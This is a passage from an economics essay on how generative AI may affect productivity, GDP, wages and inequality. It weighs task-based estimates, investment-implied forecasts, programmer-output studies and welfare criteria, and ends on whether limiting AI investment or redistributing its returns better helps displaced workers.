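| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Larger saving | 20% | 23% | 45% | 2.1% |
| More tasks exposed | 50% | 23% | 15% | 1.7% |
| More tasks worth automating | 20% | 80% | 15% | 2.4% |
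| Both kinds of wider coverage | 50% | 80% | 15% | 6.0% |
| All three changes | 50% | 80% | 45% | 18% |

Doubling any input doubles the estimate, but some inputs could rise further than others. If AI saves only labour, the cost saving cannot rise much above 55 percent, less than four times Acemoglu's figure. The share of output that AI affects could in principle rise from 4.6 percent to nearly 100 percent, more than twentyfold. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore small mainly because he assumes that AI will affect few tasks.

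Much of the evidence behind that assumption is out of date because AI has improved. The exposure ratings date from 2023, when chatbots could not reliably carry out a long task on their own. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for its own custom system. The developer of a language model can spread its cost over millions of customers. Models are also becoming more efficient, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites an estimate that better algorithms make them three times more efficient each year. The estimated savings are outdated too, since AI agents can now finish some software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Acemoglu's caution about hard tasks holds up better, because AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer.

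Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same formula with newer inputs. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It forecasts a gain in productivity and GDP of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Its inputs also predate the models of 2026.

*contra acemoglu on ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. His formula covers the cost of existing tasks, so it excludes the gain if AI helps someone invent a better battery. Using better inputs in the formula would not answer this objection.

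### What companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use investment data rather than task ratings. They ask how productive AI would have to be to justify the hyperscalers' spending, and conclude that it could add between 5 and 58 percent to GDP by 2030.

In the model, a company keeps buying AI equipment until the last dollar earns just enough to cover a 15 percent return for investors and 25 percent depreciation. The amount it wants is then proportional to the AI sector's productivity, so a company that wants twice as much must believe that productivity has doubled.

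Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced equipment as it wore out, they owned $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of it. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion. They assume that the companies expand to the new level in the first year and then replace what wears out for three years, so for an expansion by a factor of m,

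2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × m).

The solution is m ≈ 2.7, where m is the factor by which the AI sector's output is multiplied. The sector produced about 3.1 percent of GDP before the boom, so this increase adds roughly 5 percent to the economy.

Wachter and Wachter get the higher figures by also assuming a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
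|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

The probability-weighted average is about 26 percent, but only the 5 percent figure comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent figure because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they defend the range by comparing it with industry forecasts. Some of those forecasts are higher, such as Elon Musk's prediction in May 2026 that the economy would double in five or six years.

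Even the 5 percent figure reflects what managers believe, which can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this, and give the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s as an example of heavy investment that demand did not justify. Companies may also overspend because they are racing for the same customers. If five companies each build enough to serve half the market, together they will have two and a half times the capacity they need. Wachter and Wachter reply that each company's own spending still implies a large increase in productivity, by a factor ranging from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle. This does little to answer the objection if each company is overestimating the share of the market it will win.

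The result also depends on how much of the AI sector's output goes to capital. The expansion adds about $1.05 trillion of equipment, which has to earn 40 percent, or $420 billion, a year. In the model, capital receives a third of the sector's output, so output must rise by $1.26 trillion, about 5 percent of GDP in 2022. But data centres employ very few people, so capital's share could be larger. If it were 80 percent, output would have to rise by only $525 billion, or 2 percent of GDP, and about $260 billion of that would go on replacing worn-out equipment. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low, because customers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it.

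### Productivity figures so far

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but by only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The government later revised GDP growth for the quarter upwards, so the 3.6 percent will probably rise too. One quarter is weak evidence, though, since the rate was 1.4 percent the quarter before. Growth over the full year equaled the long-run average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

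Whether 2.1 percent is good depends on the comparison. Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* in February that productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade, and argued that AI was beginning to raise productivity. His evidence included a revision that removed 403,000 jobs from the 2025 payroll figures while output growth stayed strong. Wells reports that the official figure for the year turned out to be 2.2 percent, still well above the 1.4 percent average.

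The acceleration in productivity growth seems to have started too early for AI to explain most of it. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates it to the beginning of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT appeared and before many firms could have reorganised their work around it. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far and that the recent pickup mostly has older causes, but they think large and lasting effects are likely. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI*, Pethokoukis (2026), an optimist at the American Enterprise Institute, accepts their assessment of AI's effect so far and also expects the gains to come later.

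The signs of productivity gains are stronger in the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. One would expect to see AI's effects there first, since the sector includes software publishers. But technology companies also cut staff after hiring too many people during the pandemic, which raises output per hour even without AI.

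An effect as small as the one Acemoglu expected from AI would not be visible in these figures. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, mostly because it had revised hours worked. That 0.2-point revision is nearly three times the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu expected. The national accounts also have no separate entry for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates its effect indirectly from differences between industries. The paper's main model suggests that AI raises productivity and saves on inputs.

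Surveys of managers also find small effects. Wells describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which almost 70 percent of firms used AI but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found more positive views among American executives, although the measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived. Adoption was widespread but shallow. Where firms did gain, the gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting.

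Brynjolfsson explains the delay with what he calls the productivity J-curve. If a law firm's staff spend 5 percent of their time learning to use AI, the firm bills about 5 percent less work. It has built up valuable know-how, but statisticians record only the lost output, so productivity appears to fall at first. It rises later, when the know-how increases output.

He estimates that each dollar spent on the technology itself leads to $9 or $10 of such hidden investment. At that ratio, the roughly $600 billion of AI investment in 2026 would lead to at least $5.4 trillion of hidden investment, or about a sixth of the economy. Most firms use AI only lightly, so they cannot be diverting that much effort in a single year. Either the hidden investment will take many years, or the ratio is too high for data centres. The J-curve reasonably explains why gains might come late, but a lack of measured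 gains is not evidence that they are coming.

### Growth from building and growth from use

Much of AI's contribution to GDP growth so far comes from building data centres, though people often cite strong growth in 2026 as a benefit of AI. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre and imports $600 million of the equipment, GDP that year rises by at most $400 million, and by less if the project crowds out other investment. This increase doesn't depend on whether the data centre is useful once it is built.

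Rainey reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, with software spending up 9.6 percent. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth, or 0.4 percentage points, of the 2.2 percent growth in GDP over the year to the end of 2025. Investment adds to growth only while spending keeps rising, so a country that builds $600 billion of data centres every year gets no further growth from construction after the first year.

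Growth from using AI is harder to see in the national accounts. When an insurer pays $10 million for AI services, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $10 million, but the insurer's falls by the same amount because the payment is a business expense. Total GDP therefore changes only if the insurer produces more or frees staff who produce something elsewhere. Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers already make up a noticeable part of the software industry's output. The developers' sales are encouraging because they show that customers are willing to pay for AI, but they don't yet show that those customers are producing more.

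### What happened to programmers' output

Programming is the best place to look for productivity gains from using AI, because programmers adopted it early and their tools record almost everything they do. Mert Demirer, an economist at MIT, told MIT Sloan that he hears of developers doing in minutes what used to take them a day.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program, which colleagues review before accepting (merging) them. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. The company put no limit on how much AI its staff could use.

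Output per developer hardly changed when the company announced the target, and nearly doubled only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept growing with experience. After controlling for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 50 percent to AI. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The average pull request got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

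Reviewers took on the extra work, each handling about twice as many pull requests and more often approving them without comment. Automated review came to cover more of the code than human review did. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so there is no sign yet that quality suffered. The gains were mostly in newer projects and barely appeared in old code. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact effect is uncertain. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case and its results as an upper bound for the industry at the time.

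In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured work at stages closer to the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows output after a developer had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

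| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not increased in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users.

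The doubling that He and colleagues found is compatible with a much smaller gain for customers, since a pull request is only an intermediate step. Neither study covers the whole industry. Demirer and colleagues could not see software that companies write for their own use, which may be valuable even with only 50 users. They also counted each release as one, even if it had twice as many improvements as another. Both studies end before the most capable models of late 2026, as do the older experiments they cite. In one of those experiments, AI made experienced programmers 19 percent slower.

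### Why faster work gets stuck

A program reaches its users only after someone has decided what it should do, checked the code and released it. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, unreviewed code accumulates. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work at the next stage, so more code is a very poor substitute for more review.

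For a single stage that gives code (C) and human review (H) equal weight, and with both starting at 1, this elasticity implies

output = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its starting level and the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Unlimited code would raise output by 26 percent, so better AI for writing code adds almost nothing once writing is no longer the constraint.

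Bottlenecks also limit gains in the whole economy. Suppose AI does 40 percent of all work for free, people do the other 60 percent no faster than before, and neither kind of work can substitute for the other. Output could then rise by at most 1/0.6 − 1, or 67 percent. That is still a very large gain, so bottlenecks alone do not justify estimates as small as Acemoglu's. But they are a reason not to expect ten times the output from a tool that makes someone ten times faster at one task.

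Bottlenecks can also move. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI had already taken over much of the reviewing. If AI review proves reliable, the limit may become how quickly managers can decide what to build, or how many apps people have time to use. Outside software, many of the slow steps are physical or legal, such as construction and drug trials. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) says that productivity gains from technological revolutions face frictions and take time.

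### Benefits that GDP misses or records late

GDP values most services at the price people pay. If a lawyer cuts the fee for a simple will from $400 to $40, statisticians who track the price count the saving as a rise in real output. If the client uses a free chatbot instead, $400 of legal services disappears from GDP, although the client has a will and an extra $400. Someone who could never have afforded a lawyer can also get a will from the chatbot, and GDP does not change.

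These benefits could matter a lot to individuals and still be small compared with the economy. If 100 million Americans each got $20 a month more in value from AI than they paid for it, the total would be $24 billion a year, or less than 0.1 percent of GDP. At $100 a month it would be almost 0.4 percent. GDP also leaves out some of the harms, such as the time people lose to AI-written spam.

GDP hardly measures some of AI's benefits in medicine, because a better result often costs the same as a worse one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent when two radiologists read each scan without AI. False alarms did not increase, and interim results had shown a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading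 workload. GDP may eventually reflect the time saved, but it will hardly measure the benefit to a woman whose cancer is found earlier. This is a benefit of AI more than of frontier AI investment, however, because screening systems are specialised programs that need far less computing power than the largest models.

Acemoglu's formula could miss the most in science. Carollo and colleagues mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AlphaFold is also a specialised system, but the Navier–Stokes solution depended on frontier models. According to Live Science, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found it in 88 hours in September 2026. The national accounts value research mainly at its cost, so a proof adds roughly the price of the computing, whatever it turns out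 to be worth. This proof may never have much commercial value, so it is better evidence that AI can now do difficult research than of any direct gain to the economy.

If AI sped up research enough to raise productivity growth by half a percentage point a year, output would be about 5 percent higher after ten years, seven times Acemoglu's estimate. Nobody has yet measured an effect of that size. A drug designed with AlphaFold's help still has to go through years of trials, so some gains from research AI has already sped up would not appear in GDP until the 2030s.

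## How gains are weighed against losses

AI could greatly increase a country's output and still leave some people worse off. To judge whether the country is better off overall, economists need a rule for weighing some people's income gains against other people's losses, and different rules can lead to opposite conclusions.

In a hypothetical country of 100 people, ninety workers earn 50 each and ten owners earn 200 each, for a total of 6,500. AI raises the total by 10 percent to 7,150, but each worker's income falls to 48 while each owner's rises to 283. The workers lose 180 in total and the owners gain 830.

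### The compensation test

Under the strictest rule, a change is acceptable only if nobody loses from it. The example fails this rule, as almost any real policy would. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker rule, under which a change is acceptable if the winners could repay the losers in full and still be better off. In the example, the owners could pay the losers 180 and keep 650 of their gain, so AI passes the weaker rule.

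Kaldor's own example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and hurt landowners. Allan Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, that a policy can pass the test without the winners paying the losers anything. Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should be compensated was a political question, outside an economist's expertise.

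In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Marc Fleurbaey points out that if the winners do compensate the losers, nobody loses, and the stricter rule would have approved the change anyway. If they don't, the losers are still poorer, even though the winners could have compensated them. The test also tends to favour the rich, because they can offer more money for what they want.

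The test can even give contradictory results. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass it. Suppose a country can have either two extra houses and one extra unit of computing, or one extra house and two extra units of computing. Adam likes a house twice as much as a unit of computing, and Eve likes a unit of computing twice as much as a house. Everything extra goes to Eve in the first case and to Adam in the second. Switching from the first to the second passes the test, because Adam could give Eve both units of computing, which she likes as much as everything she had before, and keep a house. Switching back also passes, because Eve could give Adam both houses, which he likes as much as everything he had, and keep a unit of computing.

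This cannot happen in the example of the ninety workers, where income is a single quantity. Feldman notes that adding up gains and losses in dollars is also safe when relative prices stay the same. AI is likely to change relative prices a lot, by making some services very cheap and perhaps making houses more expensive, if Krugman is right about crowding out. Totals in dollars are therefore a less reliable guide for AI than for a small policy change.

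Actual compensation avoids these problems. If the owners pay the 180, each worker is back at 50 and each owner has 265, which is 65 more than before. Giving everyone the same 10 percent rise would take a transfer of 630 and leave each owner with 220.

### Counting a dollar for more when the recipient is poorer

The compensation test gives a dollar the same weight whoever receives it. A social welfare function can give it more weight when it goes to someone poorer. One common choice adds up the logarithms of incomes, so an extra dollar for someone with income x adds 1/x. A dollar then counts four times as much for a worker on 50 as for an owner on 200. In the example, the sum is

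90 × ln 50 + 10 × ln 200 = 405.07 before AI, and

90 × ln 48 + 10 × ln 283 = 404.86 after it.

Welfare falls slightly even though total income has risen by 10 percent. To make welfare figures easier to interpret, economists convert them into the equally distributed equivalent, the income that would produce the same welfare if everyone had it. The equivalent falls from 57.4 to 57.3, while average income rises from 65 to 71.5. If the owners pay the workers 180, the equivalent rises to 59.1.

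Logarithms are only one possibility. A more general function is

W = Σ x^(1−ε) / (1−ε),

where ε measures aversion to inequality. Setting ε to 0 gives total income, and the limit as ε approaches 1 gives the logarithms. The table shows how the result for the example depends on ε.

| ε | Weight of a worker's dollar relative to an owner's, before AI | Change in equally distributed equivalent income |
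|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +10.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | +3.6% |
| 1 | 4 | −0.2% |
| 1.4 | 7 | −1.9% |
| 2 | 16 | −3.2% |

The change counts as an improvement when ε is below about 0.97. In its 2023 guidelines for cost-benefit analysis, the US government suggested an ε of 1.4 for agencies that wanted to weight by income, which would make this change a clear loss. The Trump administration withdrew those guidelines in 2025.

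People may favour a high ε because they believe an extra dollar improves a poor person's wellbeing more than a rich person's, which is an empirical claim. They may also think that helping badly off people matters more even when the improvement in wellbeing is the same, which data could not settle.

### What compensation costs

Governments usually redistribute through taxes and benefits, and people may work or invest less when taxes rise. If half the money in the example were lost in the transfer, the owners would have to give up 360 for the workers to receive 180, and would still be 470 ahead. They could still repay the workers in full if up to 78 percent of the money were lost.

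International trade is a real case to compare with AI, since it also raises total income and hurts some workers. In *Globalization, Inequality and Welfare*, Antràs, de Gortari and Itskhoki (2017) studied the United States from 1979 to 2007 using a welfare function that penalises inequality. They calculated that the extra inequality from trade cancelled about 20 percent of its benefits, and that the benefits would have been about 15 percent larger if the government could redistribute without discouraging anyone from working. In the example of the ninety workers, inequality cancels the entire gain because the owners receive more than all of the extra income. The gains from AI would have to be distributed much more unequally than those from trade to have that effect.

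Redistribution can still slow income growth substantially. American real incomes grew by an average of 1.31 percent a year in this period. Antràs and colleagues estimate that they would have grown by only 0.40 percent a year if taxes had become progressive enough to prevent any rise in inequality. Over 28 years, incomes would have risen by 12 percent instead of 44 percent. The estimate assumes that people reduce their taxable income quite strongly when tax rates rise. Many studies find a response about half as large, in which case redistribution would slow growth less.

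Very little compensation reached the Americans who lost their jobs to trade. Antràs and colleagues cite a study of Chinese imports by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, who found that disability payments rose more than thirty times as much as payments from the programme for workers displaced by trade. A critic of AI therefore has good reason to want more than a promise that the winners could compensate the losers.

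### When wages rise as the labour share falls

Workers need compensation only if they end up worse off. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, average wages can rise while the labour share falls, if output grows enough.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, work out when this happens. They prove that if firms compete and doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wages depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises wages. As in that example, automation is more likely to lower wages when capital is scarce.

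If the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 1, the wage is

w = λ × A × k^(1−λ),

where λ is the labour share, k is capital per hour of work and A is productivity. Suppose automation lowers λ from 0.6 to 0.5. If k is 10, the wage rises by 5 percent. If k is 3, it falls by 7 percent. In general, a slightly lower labour share raises wages when λ × ln k is greater than 1.

Using a more flexible formula, Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and all 11 other rich countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent of output, would raise wages by 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of American real wage growth from 1954 to 2019 to the falling share. In the other countries the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which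 they think held wages back.

The proof is more convincing than the estimates. Comparing technologies with different labour shares requires assuming a level of capital at which they are all equally productive, and the theory doesn't determine that level. By measuring capital in dollars or euros per hour, Autor and Kausik in effect set it at one dollar or euro per hour. The United States had roughly 200 times that much capital per hour on average, which makes automation look very good for wages. If the technologies were equally productive at $1,000 per hour instead, the simple formula above would imply that a lower labour share reduces American wages.

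Autor and Kausik also warn that wages would fall if the labour share were declining because companies had gained market power. Even when the average wage rises, some workers' pay may fall.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents another model, in which more AI lowers the labour share under the usual condition that the elasticity of substitution is above 1. More AI still raises wages as long as the elasticity is below 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings. If α is one-third, more AI raises wages but lowers workers' share of income when the elasticity is between 1 and 3, and lowers both when it is above 3.

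### Two models of AI and inequality

In the working paper *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2026), Luduvice and Pinheiro treat AI as a separate kind of capital. Their model economy has workers with degrees, workers without degrees, and business owners who own all the capital but pay some of the income from it to the graduates. Using US data up to 2024, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 between AI and the combination of graduates and equipment. Because this is below 1, cheaper AI mostly makes graduates more productive instead of replacing them.

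They then change the economy in two ways, first separately and then together. One change halves the price of AI. The other doubles its weight in production, so that firms rely on it more. The table shows the long-run results.

| Outcome | AI at half the price | Double the reliance on AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.0% | −1.9% | 0.0% |
| Consumption of workers without degrees | +0.4% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
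| Consumption of workers with degrees | +1.8% | −5.0% | −1.7% |
| Consumption of business owners | +0.7% | −0.3% | +1.1% |
| Graduate wage as a multiple of non-graduate wage (initially 1.82) | 1.85 | 1.73 | 1.78 |

Output falls in the second column because firms rely more on an input they have little of, even though it hasn't improved or become cheaper. This might happen when a chief executive orders everyone to use AI whether or not it helps. Most firms presumably adopt AI because it has improved, so the result is weak evidence that wider use would shrink the economy.

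The gains from cheaper AI are small because AI had a weight of only 2.4 percent in the part of production that uses graduates. But halving the price is also a modest change. Luduvice and Pinheiro calculate that the quality-adjusted price of AI chips fell by about 27 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, a rate at which it halves in a little over two years.

The results are worse if AI replaces graduates more easily. With an elasticity of 1.49 instead of 0.89, halving the price raises output by only 0.4 percent, and making both changes lowers it by 1.1 percent. The estimate of 0.89 comes from years when AI could do much less than it can now, and Luduvice and Pinheiro had to use spending on computers as a stand-in for AI. They also assume that workers without degrees never use AI or compete with it directly, so the small effects on that group are weak evidence of what will happen to a call-centre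 worker without a degree.

Jackson and Kanik assume that AI substitutes much more strongly for one group of workers. In their model, AI does the same work as legal clerks and routine programmers, so these workers' wages fall as the price of AI falls. The table applies their formulas to three groups of equal size that earn the same before AI arrives, using the version of the model in which only engineers can build AI. It compares pay and output with their levels when AI first becomes productive enough for firms to use.

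| Productivity of AI | Output | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of AI engineers | Pay of doctors and teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | +4% | −31% | +39% | +4% |
| Quadruples | +16% | −54% | +86% | +16% |

When AI's productivity doubles, the replaceable workers lose more than twice as much as the whole economy gains. The winners could still fully compensate them, because most of the engineers' gain is money that used to go to the replaceable workers. The sum of log wages is the same as before AI, so a welfare function with ε of 1 gives both outcomes the same value, even though the change passes the compensation test.

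In this model, retraining some replaceable workers as engineers raises their wages but leaves the wage gap between the two groups unchanged. With more engineers, firms produce more AI, which competes with the remaining replaceable workers. If replaceable workers can also help build AI, their wages eventually stop falling and begin to grow with the economy. But if AI can do their part of that work too, the gap keeps widening as AI improves.

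Although Jackson and Kanik show that these results do not depend much on the formula they use for the rest of production, the results do depend on AI being a perfect substitute for the replaceable group. If customers would pay extra to deal with a human clerk, the clerk's wage would no longer have to match the price of AI.

The two models can both be right, because they divide workers differently. AI can make graduates as a whole more productive while replacing a particular kind of graduate, such as a junior programmer. A result for all graduates could easily hide those losses.

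### What a layoff costs

Jackson and Kanik assume workers can move to other tasks immediately and at no cost, but real layoffs do more damage than this implies. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses η for the fraction of lost wages that displaced workers recover through new jobs, benefits or other sources. New technology could in principle push η above 1, for instance if the data-centre boom creates better jobs than the ones AI removes, but in past episodes of displacement η was consistently below 1.

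The losses can last for years. In 1993, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied experienced workers in Pennsylvania who had lost their jobs at struggling firms. Six years later, these workers were still earning about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that losing an established job in a mass layoff costs American men a total of 1.4 years' earnings if unemployment is below 6 percent, and 2.8 years' earnings if it is above 8 percent. Workers might lose less to AI than to a factory closure if AI removes jobs while unemployment is low, as it was in late 2026.

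Average incomes don't show how these losses are distributed. In the country with ninety workers, an average fall from 50 to 48 could mean that every worker lost 2, or that nine workers fell from 50 to 30 and the other 81 lost nothing. The total loss is 180 in both cases, so the compensation test gives the same result. With logarithms, the equally distributed equivalent falls by 0.2 percent in the first case and 1.1 percent in the second. The government would also find it harder to repay the workers in the second case, because it would have to find out which nine had lost their jobs to AI.

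Work also gives people things that pay does not measure, such as company, a routine and a sense of being useful. In a 1998 study of German data, Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found that unemployment lowered men's life satisfaction by much more than lost income could explain. Luduvice and Pinheiro's measure of welfare would leave out this loss because it counts work only as a burden.

The harm of being out of work may depend on what other people expect. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that Germans who had been unemployed for a long time became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although little else changed. Being out of work might therefore hurt less if AI had replaced nearly everyone than if it had replaced only a few people. The second case is more relevant for the next several years.

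### How fast the change happens

Suppose AI will halve the number of jobs in an occupation, and 3 percent of the workers retire or leave each year. If the change takes 23 years, employers can stop hiring and nobody has to lose a job. If it takes five years, only 14 percent will have left, and employers will lay off another 36 percent of the original workforce.

A slow change is easier on people who already have jobs, but it can still hurt young people. If employers stop hiring for 23 years, a whole generation has to find other work. American payroll data already show something like this on a small scale.

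Comparing the economy before and after the change also leaves out what people give up during the transition. In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, business owners eventually consume 0.7 percent more when AI becomes cheaper. But they have to pay for the investment first, and over the whole period they are slightly worse off.

### What a delay would cost

Suppose AI will raise output by 1 percent over ten years, in equal steps, and then add nothing more. If these gains start a year later, output in each of ten years is 0.1 percent lower than it would have been. The total loss is 1 percent of a year's output, or about $330 billion for an American economy of $33 trillion. If AI will raise output by 10 percent, the same delay costs $3.3 trillion.

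These costs can be compared with the losses from layoffs that a delay might prevent. A worker on $60,000 who loses 1.4 years' worth of earnings loses $84,000, so preventing a million such layoffs would save workers $84 billion, about a quarter of the smaller estimate of $330 billion. But if the $330 billion would have gone to people with four times the workers' income, logarithmic weights would reduce its value to about $83 billion, roughly equal to the workers' savings. With the larger estimate, a one-year delay would have to prevent almost ten million layoffs to break even.

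Delaying AI development does little for workers if the same people lose their jobs a year later. To help, a delay would have to give older workers time to retire, or students time to choose other careers. Some of the harms of a delay are hard to express in money. If AI leads to a new cancer drug, a patient who dies during the delay cannot benefit from it.

People born more than a decade from now would lose nothing in this example, because output reaches the same level in the end. They would lose a lot from a permanent halt, and they would also lose from a temporary one if AI permanently raises the growth rate. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, a one-year delay leaves output about half a percent lower in every later year.

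If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, they double in 35 years. A welfare function that favours workers over owners because workers are poorer will also favour today's workers over their better-off grandchildren. But there may be a great many future people, and even small gains add up if they last for centuries. Harms such as the loss of political power that Carvalho fears can also last.

### Equality and living standards

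Suppose AI raised workers' incomes from 50 to 51 and owners' from 200 to 1,000. People who care only about living standards should welcome this, because everyone has more, but those who think inequality is bad in itself will consider the country worse in at least one respect.

The best-known objection to the second view is the levelling-down objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described. If a disaster wiped out the owners' new wealth and helped nobody, the country would be more equal. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that the disaster did some good, which many people find absurd. An egalitarian can reply that a disaster can improve one thing and still be bad overall.

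The better argument for equality concerns fairness. AI models are trained on the writing of millions of people and build on decades of publicly funded research. If almost all the returns go to people who happened to own shares, everyone else can reasonably complain about how the gains were divided, even if they gained a little themselves. That complaint would be weaker if the owners had earned the wealth entirely through their own work.

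Parfit instead proposed giving priority to people who are badly off, however well off others are. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters is whether people have enough. On either view, the owners' extra 800 each is not a harm in itself, but it makes leaving any worker in poverty harder to excuse, because a small part of that gain would be enough to help.

These disagreements affect how reassuring Autor and Kausik's result is. If the result is right, automation can make the average worker richer while the labour share falls, and a critic who cares only about living standards has less reason to object. But Autor and Kausik also write that a falling labour share makes income and wealth more unequal, so an egalitarian could accept all their estimates and still oppose the outcome.

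Inequality can also lower living standards. If the owners spend some of their new income on second homes in cities where land is scarce, rents will rise. A worker who spends a third of her income on rent and gets a 2 percent raise is worse off if her rent goes up by 10 percent. Inequality can also lower living standards through politics. Krugman worries that the very rich can buy influence over laws that affect everyone else's pay. Even someone who doesn't object to inequality itself would have to count these losses.

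## Limiting AI investment or sharing its returns

Someone could be right about all these losses and still choose the wrong remedy. Economists generally hold that a policy should act directly on the harm it is meant to fix. Jagdish Bhagwati and V. K. Ramaswami worked out a well-known case in 1963. If factories hire too few people because factory wages are artificially high, a tariff on imports will increase hiring but also raise prices for shoppers. A subsidy for factory jobs increases hiring just as well without raising prices.

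By this rule, limiting investment is a poor way to help people whom AI displaces. In the earlier example of ninety workers, cancelling AI would spare the workers a loss of 180 but cost the owners 830, while keeping AI and transferring 180 from the owners to the workers would leave nobody worse off. The rule gives more support to the critics' argument about crowding out. If data centres push up interest rates and use up scarce electricity, the spending itself causes the harm, so taxing it would address the harm directly. But a smaller federal deficit would also lower interest rates, without blocking any data centres.

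### Why critics distrust a promise to share

Critics reply that the transfer may never come. If the ninety workers see only a one-in-four chance that Congress will repay them, they should expect to lose 135 on average, so they have good reason to prefer no AI at all. The tiny payments to Americans who lost their jobs to trade make such doubts reasonable. Delaying redistribution could also make it harder, if the winners use their new wealth to sway elections and block the taxes. A pause in building AI may be easier to reverse, since Congress can end it at any time.

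Even if Congress keeps a promise to share AI's returns, the public's share can shrink. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that if capital taxes pay for a basic income, owners of capital will want the payments to grow more slowly than their own incomes. If profits grow 10 percent a year and the payments grow 3 percent, the ratio of payments to profits will fall by about three quarters in 20 years.

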